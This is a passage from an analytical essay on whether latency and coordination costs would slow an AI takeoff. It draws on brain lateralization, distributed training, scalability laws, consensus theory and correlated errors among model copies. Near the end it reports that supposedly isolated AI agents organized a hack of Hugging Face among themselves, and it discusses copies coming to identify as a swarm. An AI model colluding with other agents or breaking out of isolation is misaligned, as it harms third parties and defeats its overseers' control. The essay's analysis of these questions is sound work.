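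A comparison across species gave less support to the conjecture that delay forces larger brains to specialize. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse et al., 2023) used limb preference in 28 species as a sign of specialization, and only two of its six preregistered predictions came true. Species with larger brains had more right-sided individuals, as predicted, but fewer left-sided ones. The share of individuals with no preference was unrelated to brain size, whereas the conjecture implies that it should fall as brains get larger. Limb preference is only one kind of asymmetry, so this result counts against the conjecture without refuting it.

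Ringo and colleagues supported the conjecture with a simulation of two connected hemispheres. They trained some networks in which a signal took one time step to cross between hemispheres and others in which it took ten, then cut the connections. When the networks had little time to answer, the ones with short delays lost more accuracy, which suggested that their hemispheres had depended more on each other. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013) reanalyzed these results in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric collaboration*. When they shifted the short-delay curve by nine steps, the difference between the two delays, it almost exactly matched the long-delay curve. The longer delay had postponed cooperation by the extra crossing time but had not otherwise reduced it. The hemispheres also shared output units, so they could influence each other without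 using the slow connections.

Cipollini and Cottrell proposed instead that the hemispheres specialize in childhood, when thin, immature fibers make signal timing unreliable, and cooperate closely once the fibers mature. On this account, a long but predictable delay does little harm. Even if Ringo and colleagues are right, the specialized halves still belong to one person, which makes them modules rather than sub-agents.

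### Training one model in several places

AI developers face a more practical version of the problem, because their largest training runs are outgrowing the power supply of a single site. In the usual method, many copies of a model each process part of the data. After every step, the copies exchange their proposed changes and apply the same combined update. *Agora* (2026) describes this as a series of global barriers that keep the copies from drifting apart. Cannell expected fast minds to drift apart in the same way. The exchanges happen several times a second, so long distances between copies can slow training. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) found in simulations that even tens to hundreds of kilometers of fiber can significantly reduce the share of time the chips spend on useful work.

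Developers have nevertheless trained leading models this way. According to *Multicluster training*, Google trained Gemini synchronously across several sites, and OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, is technically feasible. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to cross that network, about as long as it takes to travel between the two temporal lobes along Ringo and colleagues' average nerve fiber.

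Whether a model can be spread over long distances depends largely on what developers divide. Copies that work on different data can wait for each other's updates, but splitting the calculations inside a layer of the network requires exchanges too frequent for long distances, according to NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips. *PowerScale* (2026) reports that Microsoft does split a model across sites in its "AI superfactory", but describes this approach as inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks.

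The newest methods let the copies drift apart and then merge them. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google divided the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy without waiting for the others. At every step, each group sends one of the model's 24 fragments of weights to a central program in the background, so each fragment is synchronized only once every 24 steps. The program combines the groups' changes and returns the result two steps later. Even at five steps a second, that delay is 400 milliseconds, twice as long as a signal needs to reach the far side of the Earth and return.

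The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones at every size tested, up to 9 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronization over the same distances.

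In one experiment, the team measured the value of agreement among groups of chips. They trained a small model on eight groups that ran at different speeds, and varied how long the central program waited for the slower groups.

| Rule for combining updates | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
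| Proceed after one reports and a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Too little agreement clearly did harm, especially to vision, but the brief grace period recovered nearly all the loss. The grace period added no training time because the program waited while the chips were still computing.

A 12-billion-parameter model has only about 1% as many parameters as the largest current models, so the method could still have problems at that scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that training over the open internet, on thousands of scattered computers, is still far behind frontier training. But so far, distance has not forced developers to build several minds, because the copies in these runs end up as one model, which can then run in one place.

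### How large and how fast

Sandberg's estimate for a human-speed mind extends to faster ones. Suppose a mind needs one signal to cross it for every tenth of a second's worth of human thinking it does. If it thinks $k$ times as fast as a person and its signals travel through fiber, it can be at most $20{,}000/k$ kilometers wide without having to wait for them.

| Speed compared with human thought | Greatest width |
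|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km |
| 1,000 | 20 km |
| 200,000 | 100 m |
| 1 million | 20 m |
| 1 billion | 2 cm |

A present-day neural network would tolerate less distance if engineers spread every layer across the whole machine. Suppose it writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, passes each through 100 layers and needs two exchanges between chips per layer. In a 100-meter hall, the 200 exchanges would add 0.1 milliseconds to the 10 that each token takes, a slowdown of 1%. Over 10 kilometers of fiber, they would add 10 milliseconds and halve the network's speed. Inside the hall, the network would lose half its speed only if it otherwise ran 100 times as fast. These figures are optimistic because every connection also takes time to load and unload data, as the researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer, but engineers can keep the chips that communicate most within a few meters of each other.

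Latency therefore starts to matter for a tightly connected mind the size of a city, or for one the size of a building that runs a hundred or more times as fast as today's models. Neither seems necessary for superintelligence. Chan and colleagues estimated that one developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Matching the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition would take something like 1% of those computers, or 10% to do the work in a tenth of the time. That much hardware might fit on a single site. It may be unable to run a single mind as capable as all those experts together, but the speed of light would not be the reason.

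Where latency does limit a system, it delays takeoff very little in ordinary time. The day or two that Cannell's fast mind experiences while waiting for a website is a fraction of a second for everyone else. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes 200 milliseconds, so a worldwide system could complete 432,000 such exchanges in a day, one after another. To lose a month to latency, it would have to make about 13 million of them in sequence, with no useful work to do while it waited. In a 100-meter hall, the same 13 million exchanges would take 13 seconds. A long delay would require many exchanges that can't overlap or a lot of work between them, and both depend on the task and on how the parts reach agreement.

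## How much delay does coordination add in theory?

Suppose a swarm of AI agents has to design a better AI. Some of the work has to happen in order, since the agents can't analyze an experiment before running it, or run it before deciding what to measure. The agents also have to exchange findings and sometimes agree on what to do next. Computer scientists and economists have worked out formulas for these sources of delay, but only some of the formulas support premise 3, that coordination takes longer in larger systems.

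### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one step at a time. Engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it by two-thirds. The machine could then run only five to seven times as fast as a single processor, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

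Others turned the argument into a formula, now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $s$ of a task is serial, meaning that its steps must happen one after another, then $N$ workers can finish the task at most this many times as fast as one worker:

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

If 5% of a task can't be split among workers, 20 workers finish it about 10 times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast, but no number of workers can make it 20 times as fast. If one worker would need a year, any number would need at least 18 days. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that small teams of AI agents also stay within this limit.

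Amdahl's law leaves out communication, so the delay it describes doesn't come from coordination. In the formula, an extra worker may add almost nothing but never makes the task take longer. The serial steps would also delay a single large mind, unless it took each step faster than the members of a swarm do. Enlarging a neural network lets it do more at each step, but usually makes the steps slower. Amdahl's law therefore limits any takeoff that relies on more computing rather than faster computing, whether the computing goes to one mind or many.

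Amdahl compared one large machine with several small ones. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at once. A single machine with twice the hardware would be four times as fast, according to a rule of thumb of the time. That rule no longer holds, and today's AI models run on thousands of parallel chips.

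John Gustafson objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people usually use a bigger computer to do a bigger task in the same time, such as a more detailed simulation, rather than to finish the same task sooner. Most of the extra work can be done in parallel. If a machine with $N$ processors spends a share $s$ of its time on serial work, it does $N-s(N-1)$ times as much work as one processor could do in that time. With 5% of the time serial, 1,000 processors do 950 times as much work as one. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

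The two formulas agree once $s$ refers to the same thing in both. If serial steps take 0.4% of the time on 1,024 processors, they would take about 0.0004% of the time a single processor needs for the same enlarged task. Amdahl's formula then gives a speedup of about 1,020, as Gustafson's does.

Takeoff involves fixed tasks as well as growing ones. A developer who wants the next model as soon as possible has a fixed task, and beyond some point adding workers hardly speeds it up. But a larger swarm could try a hundred designs instead of one, and the best of them may be a bigger improvement. That would shorten takeoff by making each generation of AI better, even if each took just as long to produce.

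### Keeping everyone up to date

Neil Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyzed a formula that does include communication, the "universal scalability law":

$$C(N)=\frac{N}{1+\sigma(N-1)+\kappa N(N-1)}$$

$C(N)$ is the throughput of $N$ processors relative to that of one. The parameter $\sigma$ corresponds to Amdahl's serial share and includes time spent waiting for something that only one processor can use at a time. The parameter $\kappa$ measures the delay from keeping the processors' copies of shared data consistent. Each pair of processors has to exchange updates, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of $N$. If $\kappa$ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If $\kappa$ is above zero, throughput peaks at $\sqrt{(1-\sigma)/\kappa}$ processors and falls as more are added. Gunther compares this to Brooks's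 law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

The table compares the three formulas with 5% serial work and, purely for illustration, a $\kappa$ of 0.0001.

| Workers | Speedup on a fixed task (Amdahl) | Work done in a fixed time (Gustafson) | Throughput with updates between all pairs (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
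| 97 | 16.7 | 92 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 | 0.95 |

Throughput in the last column peaks near 97 workers, and 10,000 workers get less done than one. If large AI systems behaved like this, premise 3 would be right. But a developer with 10,000 agents could put 97 of them on the task and give the others something else to do, so in practice throughput on the task would level off rather than fall.

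The ceiling also depends on how the system works. Gunther proved that the law describes a worst case, in which all processors make requests at the same moment, as if every machine in a factory broke down at once and had to wait for the same repairman. The system performs better when requests are staggered. $\kappa$ is zero in a parallel text search, where the searchers don't change anything the others need, but not in an online reservation system, where everyone writes to the same records. Reducing $\kappa$ to a hundredth of its value would move the peak from 97 workers to 975.

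A large group takes very long to coordinate if every agent must talk to every other. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If each conversation takes one minute and each agent can talk to only one other at a time, they need 999 rounds, or almost 17 hours. Few human organizations work this way, because most employees report to a manager instead.

### Passing results up a tree

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He asked which organizations are efficient, judging them by the number of managers and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

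Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest arrangement he found. Suppose $P$ managers have to add up $N$ figures. Each manager first adds up an equal share of the figures, at one figure per step. Half of the managers then send their totals to the other half, who add them to their own. This repeats until one manager has the grand total. The number of managers still working halves each time, so the whole process takes

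$$\frac{N}{P}+\log_2 P$$

steps. With 1,024 managers and 1,024,000 figures, that is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 steps, where one manager would need about a million. If 1,023 managers all reported directly to one boss, they would need about 2,024 steps, because the boss would have to read 1,023 totals. Doubling the number of managers would cut the tree's delay to 511 steps but raise that of the flat organization to 2,547.

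If the task grows along with the organization, each doubling in size adds a single step, so growing from a thousand members to a billion adds only 20. Some added delay is unavoidable. If an agent can read one message per step, the number of agents whose findings have reached it can at most double with each step, so gathering the findings of $P$ agents in one place takes at least $\log_2 P$ steps. Premise 3 is literally true of such tasks, but the delay grows very slowly.

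Dividing a decision can even improve it. Schulte and Grüner considered managers who look for the best candidate by comparing two at a time and sometimes keep the worse one. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and managers make mistakes in 1% of comparisons. By Schulte and Grüner's formula, one manager working through the whole list picks the best candidate only about 10% of the time, because a candidate who appears early has to survive hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers in a tree, no candidate faces more than 10 comparisons, and the best one wins 90% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake.

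Radner's result applies to operations like adding or finding a maximum, where neither the order nor the grouping of the items matters. A partial total also takes no more time to read than one of the original figures. Research findings often can't be combined this way. A manager who merges two teams' reports either passes on a longer report, which takes longer to read, or leaves out something a colleague elsewhere may have needed.

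Delay does more harm when circumstances change quickly. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, compared ways of dividing resources among shops whose needs keep changing. In his model, a central office that decides for 1,024 shops uses data 14 steps old. If 32 divisions each decide for 32 shops, their data are only 9 steps old, and the whole organization does about 4% more computing. But the central office still has to divide resources among the divisions, using data 18 steps old.

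Stale information can make a centralized organization less efficient as it grows, but Van Zandt and Radner (1999) found in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that it doesn't have to, because a large organization can combine a few recent figures with many older ones. In some of their cases, a large organization did at least as well as a small one by imitating how the small one processed information.

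The tree formula reappears in a theory of AI agents. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes teams of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each agent reads an equal share of a long text. For some tasks, the agents must keep track of something that changes throughout the text, such as the position in a chess game described move by move, and $w$ agents reading a text of length $N$ then need on the order of $N/w+\log w$ steps. Finding a single fact, however, takes a fixed number of steps and almost no communication.

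Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that one agent can always imitate the team with about the same total amount of computing, so a team can save time but little computing. It can save much time only if its communication grows with the task, because a single agent can quickly solve anything that a team solves with a fixed number of messages.

### Reaching agreement

Agents may also have to agree on a choice, such as which of two designs to train next, before they act on it. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee such agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. An agent that receives no message from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is only slow. It may wait forever for a reply, but if it goes ahead without one, the two may make different choices.

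This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Engineers use protocols such as Paxos and Raft, which settle a decision once a majority has confirmed it. These protocols never produce two conflicting decisions, and although they could in principle stall, they normally finish within a few exchanges when messages arrive promptly. A majority rule also means the group doesn't have to wait for its slowest member. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of responding late, at least one almost certainly will, but the chance that half of them will is negligible.

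Even without failures, agreement takes time. Two copies of a database on opposite sides of the Earth can answer queries immediately, at the risk of giving different answers, or they can check with each other first, which takes 200 milliseconds. If the connection fails completely, the copies can't keep answering every request and also stay consistent, a result known as the CAP theorem.

AI agents face a similar choice, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). They can wait until they have all finished reasoning, or reach a conclusion sooner and risk understanding the facts differently.

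Waiting for coordination can take up most of a system's time. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) cites measurements in which leading versions of a simple kind of database spent up to 90% of their time this way. A version that needed no coordination ran more than a hundred times as fast, so most of the delay in this case was avoidable.

### Work that needs no agreement

Hellerstein conjectured in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved, a theorem about which computations can do without coordination. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. In symbols, if $P(S)$ is what program $P$ concludes from the information $S$, then

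$$S\subseteq T \implies P(S)\subseteq P(T)$$

By the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can produce consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. The machines running such a program may still send each other data, but none has to stop and make sure that it has received all the data.

Hellerstein and Alvaro give two similar examples, only one of which requires coordination. Tasks in a database deadlock when they wait for each other in a circle. A machine that detects such a circle can report it at once, because no later message will make the circle go away. But before a machine deletes unused data, it must check with all the other machines that nothing still refers to the data, because a message that hasn't arrived yet might contain such a reference.

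Research includes both kinds of conclusion. An agent that finds a valid proof, or a bug in a program, can tell the others right away, because no later discovery will change that result. But conclusions such as "nobody has found a bug" and "this is the best of our designs" depend on what every other agent has found.

Clever design can also remove the need to coordinate. Amazon engineers described an online shopping cart that many servers track at once. If one server receives "add" and then "delete" while another receives them in the opposite order, the two may end up with different carts. But if the servers record deletions in a second list that only ever grows, the order no longer matters. Checkout still required coordination until a later design had the customer's browser send a list of all earlier changes, so that each server could wait for any it was missing.

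*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to programs with several acceptable outcomes and identifies which decisions need coordination. In an election with three voters and two candidates, an official can announce the winner without coordination as soon as two ballots agree. Closing the polls before the last ballot arrives requires coordination, because it rules out results that were still possible. Choosing a leader from two candidates is the same kind of commitment. The conflict in the CAP theorem arises only for tasks that require such commitments.

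Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, used the theorem to estimate how much ordinary work needs coordination to be done correctly. Ju classified 48 of 65 standard business workflows (74%) as monotonic. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as a budget, staff or inventory. A language model calibrated on Ju's judgments rated 42% of 13,417 tasks from a database of occupations as monotonic.

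If an organization coordinates every task in the same way, but only a fraction $f$ of tasks need it and coordination multiplies the cost of a task by $c$, then the avoidable share of its spending is

$$\frac{(1-f)(c-1)}{c}$$

In Ju's simulations with AI agents, $c$ was between 2.3 and 4.4, which makes 24% to 57% of the spending avoidable. Real organizations waste less, since they don't coordinate every task equally. The classifications also depend on how one divides each workflow. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. The theorem concerns only correctness, so coordination may still speed up a monotonic task or improve its result.

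The most obvious limited resource in AI research is computing power, and a swarm would have to coordinate over who uses the chips. But it could do so rarely. For example, if each team got a fixed share of the chips for a week, no team would need to consult the others before starting an experiment that week.

### Problems that resist parallel work

Some problems may consist almost entirely of serial steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation isn't enough. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle. Solvers can divide the easy puzzles among themselves, but each blank in the hard one depends on others.

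Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic units can solve it without growing too wide or too deep. As the problem's size $N$ grows, the network's width may grow no faster than some power of $N$, and its depth, the longest chain of units, no faster than some power of $\log N$. Complexity theorists call this class TC, and Liu and colleagues call problems outside it "inherently serial". Their candidates for inherently serial problems include predicting how many colliding particles will move, finding a good sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

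The hypothesis depends on TC being smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some power of $N$. Most complexity theorists believe it is. If TC and P were the same, no problem in P would be inherently serial. Some problems in P are "P-complete", meaning that a fast parallel method for any one of them would provide one for every problem in P.

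Even if the assumption is correct, the hypothesis leaves a lot of room for parallel work. Liu and colleagues point out that it concerns the general problem, so most cases in practice may have parallel shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They also set a strict standard for what counts as parallel. For a problem of size $N$ = one million, a parallel method might take about 400 steps, the square of $\log_2 N$. If the best method instead took 1,000 steps, the square root of $N$, it would still be a thousand times as fast as taking a million steps in order, but a problem whose best method scaled this way would count as inherently serial.

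A single large mind has no advantage on serial problems, either. A current language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take a long series of dependent steps only by writing out its reasoning, and widening the network doesn't change that. A swarm can take the same steps by passing each intermediate result to whichever member needs it next.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied such handovers with questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", where different agents know different facts. In the worst case, each link in the chain of facts requires another message, and adding agents doesn't help. But a single agent that knew all the facts would also need roughly one step per link, so the team is slower only by the time it takes to send the messages.

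### A million agents

Groups of the same size can therefore have very different delays. Suppose a million agents have each finished a piece of work, and an agent needs an hour to absorb one report. If they merge their reports pairwise in a tree, one agent has the combined result after 20 hours, and everyone has it after another 20. If each agent had to read every other agent's report, it would take 999,999 hours, or 114 years.

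Premise 3 is most plausible for work in which everyone keeps changing things that everyone else depends on. Gunther's formula then applies, and a larger group may achieve less than a smaller one. Parts of AI research could be like this, such as work on a design in which every component affects all the others, though its developers would have a strong incentive to find a design that teams can work on separately. The premise is least plausible for searching, testing and proving, where agents can mostly announce what they find and carry on. Amdahl's law and the serial scaling hypothesis don't support the premise, because the limits they describe would slow a single mind as well.

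Much research probably lies between these extremes, with teams working separately for a while, then combining their results and making a new plan. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes a hundred such rounds, one after another, and that the reports stay short. At an hour per report, a million agents would spend 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, on merging reports and spreading the results. A thousand agents would spend half as long, so making the swarm a thousand times as large would add nearly three months. If the agents needed only a minute per report, the same increase in size would add less than a day and a half.

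## Would AI agents coordinate more cheaply than people do?

The estimate of five and a half months for a million agents assumed that each agent absorbs a report in an hour, believes it and wants the project to succeed. Human organizations often can't count on any of this. Employees have their own interests, talk slowly, need years of training and know things they can't easily put into a report. If AI agents avoid these problems, coordinating them might take far less time than coordinating the same number of people.

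### Conflicting interests

Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that coordination costs are what stops companies from growing. A larger company can spread its fixed costs, such as product design, over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Managers must check whether employees are serving the company or themselves, employees put effort into looking productive, and people turn down useful deals because they suspect the other side of hiding something. At some size these losses outweigh the savings.

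Dai thought that a company staffed by AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs that come from differing values, so it could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already described a way to get such loyalty from emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains. An organization could save one emulation, put it through staged situations and inspect its software until its loyalties were clear, then make as many copies as it needed. Because experience might change the copies' values, the organization would delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one from the saved version. Shulman called a group whose members accept this a superorganism. Today's AI models already work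 somewhat like this, since each new session starts from the same weights.

Copying might even help groups with different goals trust each other. Shulman imagined two hostile countries enforcing a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. If the teams were regularly reset to their saved states, each country could let them in without much fear that they would pass on its secrets.

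The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has costs too. He observed that evolution and human organizations achieve shared values on small scales, such as within a body or a team, but much less on large ones. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. Deleting copies before they change prevents this, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. He expected property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the same benefits more cheaply.

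Hanson also pointed out that members who want the same thing can still coordinate badly. Copies of an AI don't necessarily want the same thing, because an agent's goal in a task comes largely from its instructions. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model, the copies will haggle. Two copies working for one company may compete for chips if each is instructed to finish its own project first. Copying therefore removes most conflicts of interest only if the developer gives the copies a common goal.

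### Communication and training

People exchange information so slowly that large organizations usually need many layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might literally be able to "talk" to every employee, which would reduce the need for these layers.

Faster reading would save even more time than removing the layers. Suppose an agent needs only a second to absorb a report. An executive with a million workers would still take 11.6 days to hear from them one at a time, but reports merged pairwise in a tree would reach the top in 20 seconds, so even a very fast executive would want some hierarchy. The hundred rounds of merging reports and spreading the results would take 67 minutes, compared with five and a half months at an hour per report. Current models can read several books in seconds, though they may take much longer to work out what a finding means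 for their own task.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would instead fill the hierarchy with copies of the person at the top. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he was only 25% sure would prove roughly right, he pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of itself, which could review every product according to the same vision. Patel expected the copies to send each other their networks' internal states instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

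This seems too optimistic. A copy that has spent a month on another project may lack the background to use what it receives, whatever form the message takes. Patel himself wondered in a footnote whether companies would want to keep something like words, because having to be brief forces a speaker to work out what matters.

The strongest case for copying is that it avoids repeated training. People often take decades to become experts, and their employers can't duplicate them. Once a developer has trained an AI to be an excellent engineer, it pays only for the computing that each additional copy uses. Patel added that a company could copy a whole team that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects.

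A copy can also start out knowing what its colleagues know about the current project. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new AI researchers can begin with identical weights and contexts (a model's context is all the text it has in front of it). Brooks's law holds partly because somebody on the late project has to stop working to teach the newcomers, which new copies wouldn't need. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AIs could greatly increase how many can usefully work at once, though he thinks this jump would happen only once and would still leave a limit.

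### Dispersed knowledge

Even well-trained colleagues who trust each other know different things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the central problem of an economy is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, as when a shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty. To send such knowledge to a central planner as statistics, people have to lump together things whose differences may matter for the decision. Because of this, and because circumstances keep changing, Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make many of the decisions.

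Patel's answer is to merge what the copies learn. A central AI would continually send out specialized copies and absorb their experience through written summaries, internal states or direct changes to its weights. If this worked perfectly, the central planner would have the same knowledge as the copies doing the work.

In the Google experiments that let copies of a model drift apart during training, the copies merged into one good model, but they were all learning the same general task and synchronized often. Copies that have worked in different jobs for months may be much harder to combine. Hanson doubted that all their adaptations could easily be put into one mind, and noted that the copy with the best average performance across all the jobs may be much worse at each one than that job's specialist. Genewein and colleagues add that recordings of another agent's actions don't always contain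 enough information to learn good decision-making from.

The copies' contexts also diverge between mergers. Each copy reads different files and makes different assumptions, so two copies with the same weights and goal can still undo each other's work. Merging more often would help, but it would take more of the copies' time.

Hayek's argument is weaker for research than for shipping, however, and takeoff depends mostly on research. Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. In AI research, the code and experimental records are already digital, and any agent with access can read them in full. A human researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running is harder to write down, but copying an AI's weights also copies whatever sense of this it learned in training.

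### Shared blind spots

Copies that learned the same things in training also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. The two physicists disagreed for decades about how to understand the theory, but if one copy of Einstein dismissed a promising idea, the other ninety-nine would probably dismiss it too. Trammell suggests that copies of an AI model such as Claude Fable 5 have the same weakness, however smart each one is.

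A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters when a group averages its members' estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' errors, then $N$ members are worth only this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

However large the group gets, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

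| Correlation between errors | 5 members are worth | 100 members are worth | 1 million members are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Copies of present-day models are near the bottom of the table. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between copies of one model on estimation problems, so five copies were equivalent to between 1.04 and 1.32 independent estimators. Going from five copies to 30 hardly helped. A team of models from several families did better. Its error was 25.8% lower than its average member's, and it was more accurate than its best member. But on 31.5% of the problems, every model erred in the same direction, which averaging cannot correct.

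Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

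Developers can tell copies to play different roles, but this doesn't reliably make them think differently. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) assigned copies of one model the roles of advocate, domain expert and skeptic. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across six sets of problems. The skeptic was more independent on some sets. Its errors had a correlation of 0.29 with the advocate's on one set, but 0.98 on another. Giving the copies different information may not be enough either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of a model judge a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. All three observers were wrong at once far more often than if their errors had been independent, and their shared transcript explained only part of this.

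Discussion can reduce the variety further. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), agents looked for short routes through a set of cities. When they reviewed and refined solutions together, their routes were 5% to 7% longer than the best of several independent attempts.

Using models from different companies helps for now. But the research reviewed in *Shared Item-Level Error* indicates that more capable models make more similar errors, so this source of variety may shrink. Trammell expects variety to grow in the long run. He considers the present lack of diversity a severe limitation, but neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so developers could eventually train teams of AIs that think more differently from one another than people do.

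Shared blind spots make each additional copy less useful, but they don't cause delays the way waiting for a message does. They also don't give a single large mind an advantage, since it has its own blind spots and no other minds to notice them. Shared blind spots do much less harm when someone can check the answer. If one copy in a thousand finds a valid proof, the failures of the other 999 don't matter. Experiments can similarly test many ideas in AI research, as long as at least one copy thinks of trying them.

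### How AI agents treat each other

When agents work for different people, the conflicts that Dai hoped to eliminate can return. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three games in which selfish choices harm the group. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to devise strategies for each game and write them as programs. In half the requests they asked for strategies that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for selfish ones. The resulting 9,216 programs played in groups of up to 256.

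In one of the games, each player starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players, so everyone ends up with two units if all contribute and one if nobody does. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but only about 3% of it in a group of 64, because the doubled unit is split among more players.

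Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who tended to switch to the models and attitudes that had earned other users more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. This was partly because the researchers had asked for selfish strategies and had users imitate high earners. A developer that judged its agents by the group's total payoff would have no reason to prefer the selfish ones. So the result is evidence about a society of AIs with separate goals, but only weak evidence about a swarm that belongs to one company.

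Agents that cooperate may be following a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), members of a group had to contribute toward a common target to avoid a shared loss. When researchers asked several of the models which of two choices was better, they answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. But in the game, they kept contributing the same amount. Such agents cooperate well in ordinary conditions but may fail to adjust when the group needs more or less from them.

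Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had organized the hack among themselves over several days. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that talking to other agents may have led each one to see itself as part of a group. It cites earlier research in which language models could identify with their weights, a single running copy or the character they were playing. Even a conversation unrelated to identity could change which of these a model identified with, and that affected its behavior. If that is right, copies might both start and stop cooperating quickly.

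### Training agents to work together

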